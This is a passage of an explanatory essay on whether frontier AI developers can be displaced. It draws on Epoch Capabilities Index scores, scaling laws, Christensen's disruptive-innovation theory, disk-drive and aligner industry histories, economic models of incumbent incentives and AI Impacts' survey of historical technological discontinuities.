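# Can leading AI developers be overtaken? Disruptive innovation, incremental scaling and sudden breakthroughs in AI

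## What counts as a disruption, and what counts as a discontinuity?

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In late 2026 there are three: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The research institute Epoch AI ranks models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts the two models together at the top. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, when the leaders scored 169 (Mantell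 and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and xAI and Meta in the United States form a second group behind the leaders. In Epoch AI's scores up to August 2026, their best models were within about two points of one another. The strongest, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was five points below the record at the time. The neolabs are further back. These are recent research-first companies that investors fund before they have significant products or revenue. One of them, Thinking Machines, scored 150 in July.

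Whether anyone in these groups could displace the leaders depends partly on whether AI capability improves steadily or in sudden jumps, and partly on which firms make the advances. People who talk about "disruption" and "breakthroughs" tend to merge these two questions.

### How developers make a model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the developer cuts a huge quantity of text into short pieces called tokens and trains the network to predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In post-training, the developer trains the network on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement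 credits that model to years of research and heavy investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which means making a model behave as its developer intends.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, operations.

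Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how the prediction error falls as models and datasets grow. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann published one of the best known:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the average prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A and B are constants, and E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, since text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as many parameters cut the middle term by slightly more than half. The next tenfold increase cuts the rest of that term by the same proportion, so each step costs far more than the last and removes less error. A developer can therefore estimate the result of an expensive run from cheap ones, which makes it possible to plan incremental scaling (more compute and data, largely known methods). But the formula predicts only error on text,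 not which tasks a model will be able to do, and a better method can change the constants.

A reasoning model learns, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more compute per query. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1, has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. The leaders keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. Open weights matter for competition because a rival can build on them without paying for the original training.

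### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers usually measure AI with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score at the end. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out: the best models approach full marks and the test can no longer tell them apart. Old and new models have often never taken the same test at all. The paper's remedy resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

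expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The steeper the benchmark's slope, the faster scores change with capability around that point. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using models that have scores on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks. Ho and colleagues started with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs usable results on at least four.

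The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. A ten-point gap is half the distance between those two models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so if the scores rise in a straight line, that trend was not assumed in calculating them.

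A single overall score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses in particular subjects. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and fell short on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Even first place can depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but in software engineering Astra got 164 and Fable 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but still called it bad at software engineering.

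Scores also move as new results come in: Astra's 166 had become 169 by October. In November Epoch changed its statistical method, which shifted the stronger models by about one point on average, and Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, soon raised a problem with the treatment of perfect scores, which the new method trims to 99.9%. It seems wise to read little into gaps of a point or two. A different worry bears directly on challengers. Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case those models are further behind than their scores suggest. (Google DeepMind, one of the ranked companies, paid for the original paper. Epoch owns the index.)

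A record score also doesn't mean that a model can do a given job. Hong tested six models, including the top two on the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

### A jump needs a measure and a trend

A discontinuity is a jump on a stated measure far above what the earlier trend predicted. Its size is the number of years of progress it represents at the earlier rate. For example, Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models rises a little over 6 points a year and stood at about 134.3 when OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024. The model scored 142.7, which is 8.4 points above the line, or about sixteen months of progress.

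That jump falls far short of a discontinuity by the standard of AI Impacts, a research group that has searched the history of technology for such jumps and counted those worth ten or more years of progress. It still clearly departed from the trend, well outside the range Epoch would have expected for the next non-reasoning model.

Whether progress looks sudden or steady depends on the measure. Epoch's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slopes. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, rises from 25% to 72%, while its expected score on WeirdML rises from 39% to 59%. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would report a sudden leap. The same issue arises with the time horizon compiled by METR, another research organisation, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at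 a given success rate. When Epoch launched the index, five ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so steady growth in ECI meant exponential growth in the time horizon.

The choice of trend matters just as much. Epoch later fitted a line to reasoning models alone, which rises 14 points a year. o1 is less than two points above that line, so it looks ordinary by comparison. On the day of release, nobody can tell whether a jump is a single step, after which the old rate resumes, or the first point on a steeper line.

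### Two questions, four combinations

An incumbent is a firm already among the leaders, and an entrant is a firm (or, in one case below, a university team) trying to join or replace them. Both labels depend on the date. Anthropic was an entrant in early 2024 and is now an incumbent.

| | Capability stays near or below its trend | Capability jumps above its trend |
|---|---|---|
| **The advance comes from an incumbent** | OpenAI goes from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024), a gain of 2.6 ECI points in fourteen months | OpenAI releases o1 (December 2024), about 8 points above the trend for non-reasoning models |
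| **The advance comes from an entrant** | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) edges past GPT-4 by 0.3 points | A University of Toronto team enters AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest and makes errors on about 15% of images, against 26% for the runner-up |

People who predict that a newcomer will upset the industry usually have a case like AlexNet in mind. But the company that made the jump with o1 was already in the lead, so a forecast of breakthroughs is not by itself a forecast of new leaders. With Claude 3 Opus, a challenger drew level with GPT-4, then the best-known model in the world, without a jump. Its score was below the trend line, and its lead over GPT-4 was far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

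### "Disruptive" in the strict sense

The business scholar Clayton Christensen introduced the theory of disruptive innovation in 1995 to describe one way small companies beat large ones. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) restates the theory. The newcomer starts with customers whom established firms neglect, either at the cheap end of a market or among people who had not bought such a product before. Most mainstream customers consider its product inferior at first, but once it has improved enough, they switch and enjoy the lower price. Established firms tend to respond too weakly because their most profitable customers want something else.

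Most people use "disruption" for any upheaval. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) found that 66,773 general-interest articles used the theory's vocabulary between 1993 and 2016, compared with 133 articles in management journals. They judged that the terms had come to mean threat or change of any kind. Uber is Christensen's standard example of this misuse. It transformed the taxi business, but it began in San Francisco, a city with plenty of cabs, and offered a better service to people who already hired rides.

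Uber was a sustaining innovation, meaning that it improved on measures that existing customers already valued. According to the 2015 article, sustaining innovations can be incremental advances or major breakthroughs. The article includes the first iPhone among them, because Apple went after the same buyers as other smartphone makers and won them with a superior product. But the iPhone also disrupted laptops as the usual way of getting online. Whether an innovation is disruptive depends on which businesses it affects. For example, the internet was sustaining for catalogue retailers, because it helped them do what they already did, but disruptive to shops, which it undercut.

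By this standard, o1 was a radical sustaining innovation because it was better at mathematics and programming, an improvement OpenAI's customers already wanted. A cheap open-weight model that trails the leaders is a much better fit for the first stage of Christensen's pattern. It will fit the rest only if it improves enough for mainstream customers to switch to it. Many products that start this way fail, which is consistent with the theory.

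A disruptive product will therefore hardly ever show up as a discontinuity on the ECI. It starts out worse than the best models, so its release does not raise the record score. Any jump is more likely to be in price.

### Three ways to be overtaken

A developer can lose the lead in model performance, lose its customers, or go out of business. The lead changes often. On Epoch AI's scores, it changed hands nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and sometimes by margins too small to be sure of. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025 and lost it to GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later. By early September 2026, Google's newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored only 157. Gemini 4 Argon then brought Google back to within three points of the top score.

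Losing customers is slower and more damaging than falling behind on the ECI. In Christensen's account, disruption reduces an incumbent's market share first and its profits later. A developer with the best model in the world could lose customers this way if buyers decided that a cheaper model was good enough. A developer could also fall behind on the ECI and keep customers who have built their work around its products.

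Collapse is even rarer. Blockbuster, the American video-rental chain, collapsed after failing to respond to Netflix, but traditional department stores were still trading more than fifty years after the first discount department store opened. An AI developer's survival also depends on how it is funded. Google can finance years in second place from search advertising, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on revenue from AI and on investors who expect them to stay near the front.

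## Why do established firms lose to newcomers?

Established firms usually have more money, engineers and customers than the newcomers they face. Management scholars have mostly explained their defeats by looking inside the firm, at which customers managers listen to and how engineers divide up the work. Economists have compared what established firms and newcomers each stand to gain from a new product, and they conclude that even a well-run established firm can have good reason to move late. Much of the evidence comes from makers of hard disk drives and makers of the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon, two industries in which leaders rose and fell quickly.

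### Listening to the best customers

Christensen built the theory of disruptive innovation on the disk drive industry. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) recalls a friend pointing out that geneticists study fruit flies because a generation lives and dies within a day. Disk drive makers also came and went quickly, which made them almost as convenient to study.

Christensen (1993), in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, traced how the leading makers of one size of disk drive kept losing to entrants in the next. The disks shrank from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. Mainframe computers used the 14-inch drives, minicomputers the 8-inch ones and early desktop computers the 5.25-inch ones.

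A firm that made 8-inch disk drives in about 1980 sold mainly to minicomputer makers. They wanted more storage, so the firm's managers paid for better components, which those customers were sure to buy. The new 5.25-inch drives held too little for a minicomputer. Their buyers were desktop computer makers, a small and unfamiliar market, and by ordinary business standards the firm was right to leave it to start-ups. But engineers increased the capacity of small drives faster than minicomputer users' needs grew. Eventually a 5.25-inch drive held enough for a minicomputer too, and the start-ups, which had years of practice in making them, took the older market as well.

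Christensen measured both rates. For demand, he used the disk capacity that came with a median-priced computer in each market each year, and for supply, he used the average capacity of new drives of each size.

The incumbents had competent engineers, who worked hard on the new component technologies that their leading customers needed. Christensen found no statistically significant difference between incumbents and entrants in how much performance they got out of the same components. This suggests that the leaders could have built good small drives but lost because they saw too little reason to build them.

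### A new arrangement of familiar parts

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) describes another way to fail, in which the incumbent sees the new product coming, spends heavily on it and still loses. The paper distinguishes knowledge of a product's parts from architectural knowledge of how those parts work together. For a maker of large ceiling fans, a stronger motor is an incremental innovation and central air conditioning is a radical one. A portable fan is an architectural innovation because it has much the same blade, motor and controls, but they sit close together and affect one another in new ways.

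While a product is new, engineers try many ways of arranging its parts. Once the industry settles on one, firms organize around it. A fan company, for example, sets up a motor group and a blade group, which learn what to ask each other and stop considering other questions. This saves a lot of effort as long as the arrangement stays the same. When it changes, the groups keep asking the old questions, and because every part looks familiar, they may not notice the problem until there is a serious failure.

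Henderson and Clark's main evidence came from photolithographic aligners, which chip makers use to shine light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. Early aligners held the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. Proximity aligners left a small gap between the two.

Kasper Instruments had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, when it added a proximity setting to its machine. In the old design, the mechanism that set the gap only separated mask and wafer while the operator lined them up, so small errors hardly mattered. In the new one it had to hold the gap exactly during exposure, and its accuracy depended on how it was connected to everything around it. Kasper modified the old mechanism slightly and put the machine on sale. When customers complained about accuracy, the company blamed errors in processing the wafers, since it believed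 those had caused most of the trouble with contact aligners. When Canon brought out a redesigned proximity aligner, a Kasper team inspected it and pronounced it a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981. (It had other troubles too, including problems with high-volume manufacturing and rapid changes of top management.)

The design changed three more times, and each time a different firm became the market leader. The shares below are of each generation's total sales up to 1986, when the last generation was still new.

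| Generation of aligner | Leading seller | A leader of the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

Henderson and Clark collected figures on every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. They found that in nearly every case, the established firm had invested heavily in the next generation. GCA at first dismissed Nikon's stepper as a copy. Even after it took Nikon seriously, it struggled to understand why the stepper worked better. Nikon had changed how the optics fitted together with the rest of the machine, but GCA had organised its engineers by component, so few of them were responsible for how the parts connected.

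The entrants took the incumbents' own customers with better machines. Gans (2016) notes in *The Other Disruption* that prices stayed stable through all four changes. None of the four was therefore disruption in Christensen's sense, and an incumbent that watches only for cheap rivals would miss this threat.

### Skills that a new technology makes useless

Some inventions help a firm improve at what it already does, while others require skills it lacks. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson (1986) called the first kind competence-enhancing and the second competence-destroying. In cement-making, for example, much of the skill of running older upright kilns became worthless when the rotary kiln arrived in the 1890s. Experienced firms lose their head start after such an invention, and Tushman and Anderson expected more newcomers to enter and more established firms to leave. An invention that builds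 on existing skills should strengthen the firms that have them.

*Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* tested its hypotheses on the airline, cement and minicomputer industries. AcaWiki's summary reports that the results supported the basic hypotheses, although the airline industry had no competence-destroying innovations to examine.

The same invention can help established firms in one industry and hurt them in another. Jets let airlines continue their existing business. For aircraft manufacturers, however, Henderson and Clark treat the jet engine as an architectural shock. Established manufacturers knew they had to learn about jet engines but did not realize how much the technology would change the way the engine interacted with the rest of the plane, which was one reason Boeing rose to the top.

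An established firm can survive its old skills losing value if it can get new ones. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a comparison of two upheavals in cancer drug discovery, argues that researchers should ask both whether a firm's old skills have lost value and whether it has access to the new ones. A company that can hire the right scientists, or buy the start-up that employs them, is in a much better position than one that can't.

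### What each side stands to gain

Economists start from profits. Suppose an incumbent earns 10 a year from its old product. If the incumbent alone introduces a new product, its total profit rises to 15. If an entrant introduces the new product instead, the two firms compete, the incumbent's profit falls to 3 and the entrant earns 6.

If no entrant is in sight, the incumbent gains only 5 by innovating, because 10 of the 15 replaces profit it already had. Kenneth Arrow described this replacement effect in 1962. It gives a secure monopolist a weak motive to innovate, even if its managers are excellent. Economists also call it cannibalisation, since the new product reduces sales of the old one.

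Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that the threat of entry changes the comparison. If the incumbent holds back, it will not keep its 10; it will end up with 3. Innovating first is therefore worth 15 − 3 = 12 to the incumbent, against 6 to the entrant. If the innovation goes to whoever will pay most for it, for instance by buying a patent or funding a larger research team, the incumbent gets it. In general the incumbent will outbid the entrant if

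monopoly profit > incumbent's profit after entry + entrant's profit

which here means 15 > 3 + 6. The condition usually holds, because competition lowers prices and two rivals together earn less than one monopolist.

If the new product is so good that nobody buys the old one, an entrant that gets it first earns the whole 15 and the incumbent earns nothing. Each side then has 15 at stake, so the incumbent loses its advantage in the bidding.

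Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty about timing can then give the entrant the advantage. Research spending raises the chance of early success, but nobody knows when success will come. Until it does, the incumbent keeps earning 10 a year and the entrant earns nothing. An incumbent that speeds up its research is therefore partly spending money to end its own profits sooner.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the entrant's chance of succeeding in any year equals the rate at which firms discount future profits, say 10%. An incumbent that does no research can then expect, after discounting, the average of its yearly profits before and after entry. If the new product wipes out the old one, the incumbent's profit falls from 10 to 0, so the average is 5. Immediate success would raise this to 15, a gain of 10, while the entrant would gain 15. The entrant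 therefore has more reason to spend on research and is more likely to win. In the milder case, where both products survive, the incumbent's profit falls only to 3, so it can expect 6.5 without research. It would gain 8.5 by innovating, while the entrant would gain 6, so the incumbent still has the stronger motive.

By this reasoning, an incumbent is in most danger when it sees no threat, or when a new product will make its current one worthless and nobody knows when the new product will arrive. But the reasoning assumes that the incumbent can build the new product as well as the entrant, and Kasper and GCA could not.

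### Which explanation fits disk drives?

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) tries to separate these motives in the hard disk drive industry, which Christensen had made famous. Only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next disk size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. Cannibalisation and higher costs in large, old organisations could each explain the delay, while the wish to get in ahead of rivals should have made incumbents move sooner.

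The study focuses on the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes were used in desktop computers and competed directly. Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, and used this to calculate how much profit each firm would make with any given number of competitors. In the model, incumbents decide each year whether to quit, carry on or adopt the new size, potential entrants decide whether to enter, and all of them anticipate what the others will do. Igami then estimated the adoption costs that best reproduced the firms' real decisions. He could then remove one motive at a time from the model and simulate the industry's history again.

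To remove cannibalisation, Igami simulated splitting each incumbent into two independent companies, one for old drives and one for new. This roughly halved the incumbents' lag behind entrants. Removing the motive to pre-empt rivals instead increased the lag by 59%. Incumbents were slow even though their estimated cost of adoption was lower, at 1.99 compared with 4.60 for entrants. When Igami gave both the same cost, the lag became five times as large. The published version, Igami (2017), attributes at least 57% of the innovation gap between incumbents and entrants to cannibalisation.

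In the model, incumbents can also wait too long. An incumbent's estimated chance of adopting 3.5-inch drives in a given year peaked at 37% around 1988, then fell to 1%. By then a dozen firms were making the drives, and a thirteenth could not expect to recover its investment.

The entrants' estimated cost of 4.60 includes the cost of entering the industry, most of which they could recover by selling the business, so they may have been better than incumbents at the innovation itself. The estimated costs also have no usable standard errors. The model assumes that firms foresee demand and production costs perfectly, so it can't account for managers who misread the market.

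Rebecca Henderson later returned to the aligner industry to test economic explanations against organisational ones. *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, AcaWiki's summary of that work, reports that the incumbents had invested but used the money less effectively than the entrants did. Gans, drawing on Henderson's data, reports that entrants took more than half the market on average in the first year of a new design, whereas an incumbent that was first with one gained only 7%. So cannibalisation seems to explain much of what happened in disk drives, while lost understanding seems to explain much of what happened in aligners.

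### Do Christensen's own cases fit the theory?

The historian Jill Lepore made the best-known attack on Christensen in "The Disruption Machine", published in the *New Yorker* in June 2014. She argued that he had hand-picked his cases and that some of the supposed victims had done very well. Seagate, which had supposedly lost its way by moving late to 3.5-inch drives, was the largest company in the disk-drive industry in 1997, when *The Innovator's Dilemma* came out.

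Christensen's 1993 history had already reported that the 3.5-inch drive cut into Seagate's sales. By 1993, Conner Peripherals and Quantum, two pioneers of that size, had pushed Seagate into a weak third place in personal computers. Christensen credited Seagate's survival to its 1989 purchase of Control Data's drive business, which gave it advanced components and a strong position in engineering workstations. Because Seagate lost its lead in one market but prospered in another, it is a reasonable example of a company that disruption hurt but did not destroy.

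In reply to Lepore, Christensen told *Bloomberg Businessweek* that later books and articles had answered all of her criticisms. In another interview that month, he complained that people twisted the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to do. He had long argued that statistical studies were too blunt to test the theory and that researchers should look closely at cases.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh did so in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took all 77 examples of disruption from Christensen's first two books and interviewed one or more experts on each. King's later account for Entrepreneur & Innovation Exchange (2017) gives the number of experts as 82, of whom 58% were academics and the rest mostly authors of industry histories, financial analysts and people who had worked in the industries. The interviewers did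 not mention disruptive innovation until the end, so as not to influence the answers. The experts judged whether each case had four features that the theory requires:

| Feature | Cases that had it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but did not | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
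| All four | 7 |

Christensen had chosen these cases as illustrations, so if anything the sample favoured the theory. The theory's weakest point is overshooting, the claim that established firms improve products beyond what customers need. Only 17 cases showed it, so at most 17 could have passed the whole test. One doctor was asked whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, and wondered whether that would mean the risk of death had been too low.

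Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) calls this a very literal reading of Christensen and urges more caution about the conclusion. That seems fair, because a theory can describe a real mechanism even if few cases show every part of it, and 48 of the incumbents did flounder. But the mechanism requires incumbents to overshoot what customers need. If customers still want better products, an inferior one has no obvious way to enter the market.

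King and Baatartogtokh also found more ordinary explanations for many of the defeats. In at least 40% of the cases, changing conditions favoured large-scale operation, which left room for only a few firms, old or new. Some incumbents were already burdened by old commitments, such as the pensions and health care that American steelmakers had promised. In at least 30% of the cases, a new opportunity attracted a rush of firms. Incumbents joined in and often chose sensible approaches, but entrants far outnumbered them, so one of the entrants usually had the best approach. Most of the entrants failed. Hundreds of other chains, now forgotten, entered the roadside restaurant business in the same rush as McDonald's.

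Christensen's forecasting record is weak. Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that disk-drive makers were wrong to neglect the 1.8-inch drive, but 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives came to dominate and manufacturers abandoned the smaller one. In 2003 Christensen and Michael Raynor expected ultrasound to displace X-ray imaging, but X-ray imaging improved quickly and kept its place. Christensen also disparaged the iPhone's prospects and later reclassified it as disruptive to computers. King criticises this revision in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* as an after-the-fact explanation. Sood and Tellis similarly object that the theory lacks precise definitions and contains tautologies. If analysts decide which products were disruptive only after seeing who won, the theory can't be proved wrong or used to forecast.

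### How some incumbents survived

Gans looked for incumbents that had survived a change in how the parts of their industry's products fitted together. One was Canon, which put people who knew different generations of aligner into the same close-knit teams. It was often a few years late, but it learned from its competitors' machines. Gans says that Canon maintained its market share throughout. Canon did stay in business, unlike Kasper, but Henderson and Clark's figures show its share falling from 67% of proximity aligners to 21% of scanners and 9% of the first steppers.

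Mergenthaler Linotype, which made typesetting machines, survived the change from molten metal to photography although it took ten years to produce its first photographic machine. Its competitor Intertype produced one sooner by attaching the new technology to its existing design. Mergenthaler hired people who knew the new technology, had them work closely with its own engineers and designed a new machine from scratch. It could take that long because newspapers needed its typefaces, and a publisher that wanted Helvetica had to buy it from Mergenthaler. Owning typefaces did not guarantee success, since the other two established firms owned some too, but it gave Mergenthaler time to get the machine right.

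The lesson of Fujifilm is less clear. Gans argues that it survived the collapse of photographic film because it had stopped thinking of itself as a film company and kept digital research inside its main laboratories, whereas Polaroid kept that research separate. King and Baatartogtokh call the story of Fujifilm's success in digital cameras a myth. They say its cameras barely covered their operating costs, and that the company prospered by using its knowledge of chemistry and information technology to move into coatings, cosmetics and document processing.

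Managers who fear disruption often set up an independent unit to pursue the new technology. Gans doubts that this works when a product's whole design changes, because the parent company can't absorb what the unit has learned. But the unit may be able to take over from its parent, as happened at Quantum. Quantum had been one of the most successful makers of 8-inch disk drives, but it missed the 5.25-inch generation almost completely and was losing its revenue by 1986. It then merged with Plus Development, a partly owned subsidiary that made 3.5-inch drives, dropped its old products and put the subsidiary's executives in charge. Christensen reports that most observers considered the result a new company.

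Newcomers and established firms often make a deal. Matt Marx, David Hsu and Gans studied more than fifty years of start-ups in automatic speech recognition. Among entrants that began by competing with incumbents, those with disruptive technologies were four times as likely as the others to switch to cooperating with them. Vlingo, for example, launched its own speech app to prove that people would use it, then licensed the technology to the companies it had been competing against. Disney worked with Pixar on computer animation and eventually bought it. In such cases the new technology succeeds and the old firm keeps its customers. For the old firm to be displaced, the entrant must also be able to refuse a sale, or the buyer must be unable or unwilling to pay.

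### When to expect displacement

These explanations apply in different circumstances. For AI, each of them turns on facts that someone could check before knowing who won.

| Explanation | An entrant is likely to win if | What to check for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen's neglected customers | Leading products exceed many buyers' needs, and a cheaper product is improving faster than those needs grow | Would most customers notice if they had to use last year's best model? Do the leaders leave the cheap end of the market to others? |
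| Henderson and Clark's new arrangements | Familiar parts now depend on one another in new ways | Do separate teams at the leading firms handle each stage of training? Can the leaders reproduce a rival's result once they know its ingredients? |
| Tushman and Anderson's obsolete skills | Existing skills and equipment lose their value, and incumbents can't acquire replacements | How much of a leader's staff, software and hardware would the new method still use? Can the leader hire or buy the people who understand it? |
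| Arrow's replacement effect | The incumbent expects no rival soon, and the new product would mainly replace its own sales | How much current profit would a leader lose by releasing the new system? Is any rival close to releasing one? |
| Reinganum's uncertain race | The new product would make the old one nearly worthless, and nobody knows when it will arrive | Would customers drop current models entirely? Is the leader earning large profits from them in the meantime? |
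| Weight of numbers | Many entrants try different approaches, and trying is cheap | How many independent groups can afford a serious attempt? |

According to Gilbert and Newbery's argument, however, a leader should keep its place if it sees the threat, can build or buy the new product in time, and would earn more alone than it and the newcomer would earn combined if they competed. Gans would add that a leader has longer to respond if it controls something every customer still needs, as Mergenthaler did with its typefaces. For an AI developer, that might be computing capacity or software that customers already use every day.

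## How often does a technology jump ahead of its trend?

Forecasts of a sudden breakthrough in AI often appeal to history, and especially to aeroplanes and the atomic bomb. A few famous cases can't show how common such jumps are, so AI Impacts tried to collect and measure them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. The researchers found ten events that clearly moved at least one trend forward by more than a century. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten one by one. (Grace's article opens with a count of 37 trends and closes with 38.)

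### How a jump becomes a number of years

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trend. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt steps, and offered rewards, which *Discover* magazine put at $50 to $500. For each case, they looked for historical data on something the invention should have improved, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. They have not finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions, and they left out many for lack of data.

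The George Washington Bridge in New York shows how the calculation works. The record span for a suspension bridge rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year, as Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, explains. In 1931 the new bridge beat that record by more than 500 metres. At the old rate, 500 metres would have taken about 132 years. Only two had passed, so the bridge was about 130 years early. In general:

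years ahead = (new record − old record) / earlier progress per year − years since the old record

If a trend grows by a steady percentage, the same formula works with logarithms.

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and large if it is at least a hundred years ahead. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to stand clearly outside it. The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event can raise several related measures.

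| Event | What jumped | Years ahead | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | The Egyptian monarchy |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | A company led by Cyrus Field |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel |
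| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | A new company founded by Field |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 | The German military |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | The airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | The Port of New York Authority |
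| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 | The US government |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | The Soviet government |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 | American university physicists |

### Cables and bombs

Before 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. The first cable, which failed after six weeks, carried a 98-word message from Queen Victoria in about sixteen hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the time needed to send 140 characters, which gives the jump of 2,085 years. Grace calculates that a ship would still have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts also tracked the amount of information that communication lines could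 carry, and how far, from 1840 to 2015, and found no jump of even ten years.

Nuclear weapons also jumped far ahead of the trend in explosive power by weight, but showed no clear gain in power per dollar. In about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at about 7,000 years of progress, and at more than 3,000 even with other reasonable trend lines. But each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, while TNT had cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. These cost estimates are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

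AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress is smoother on measures people care a great deal about, because they search hard for small improvements and usually find plenty. If that is right, the price of a given level of AI performance should change more smoothly than the score on an obscure test.

### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

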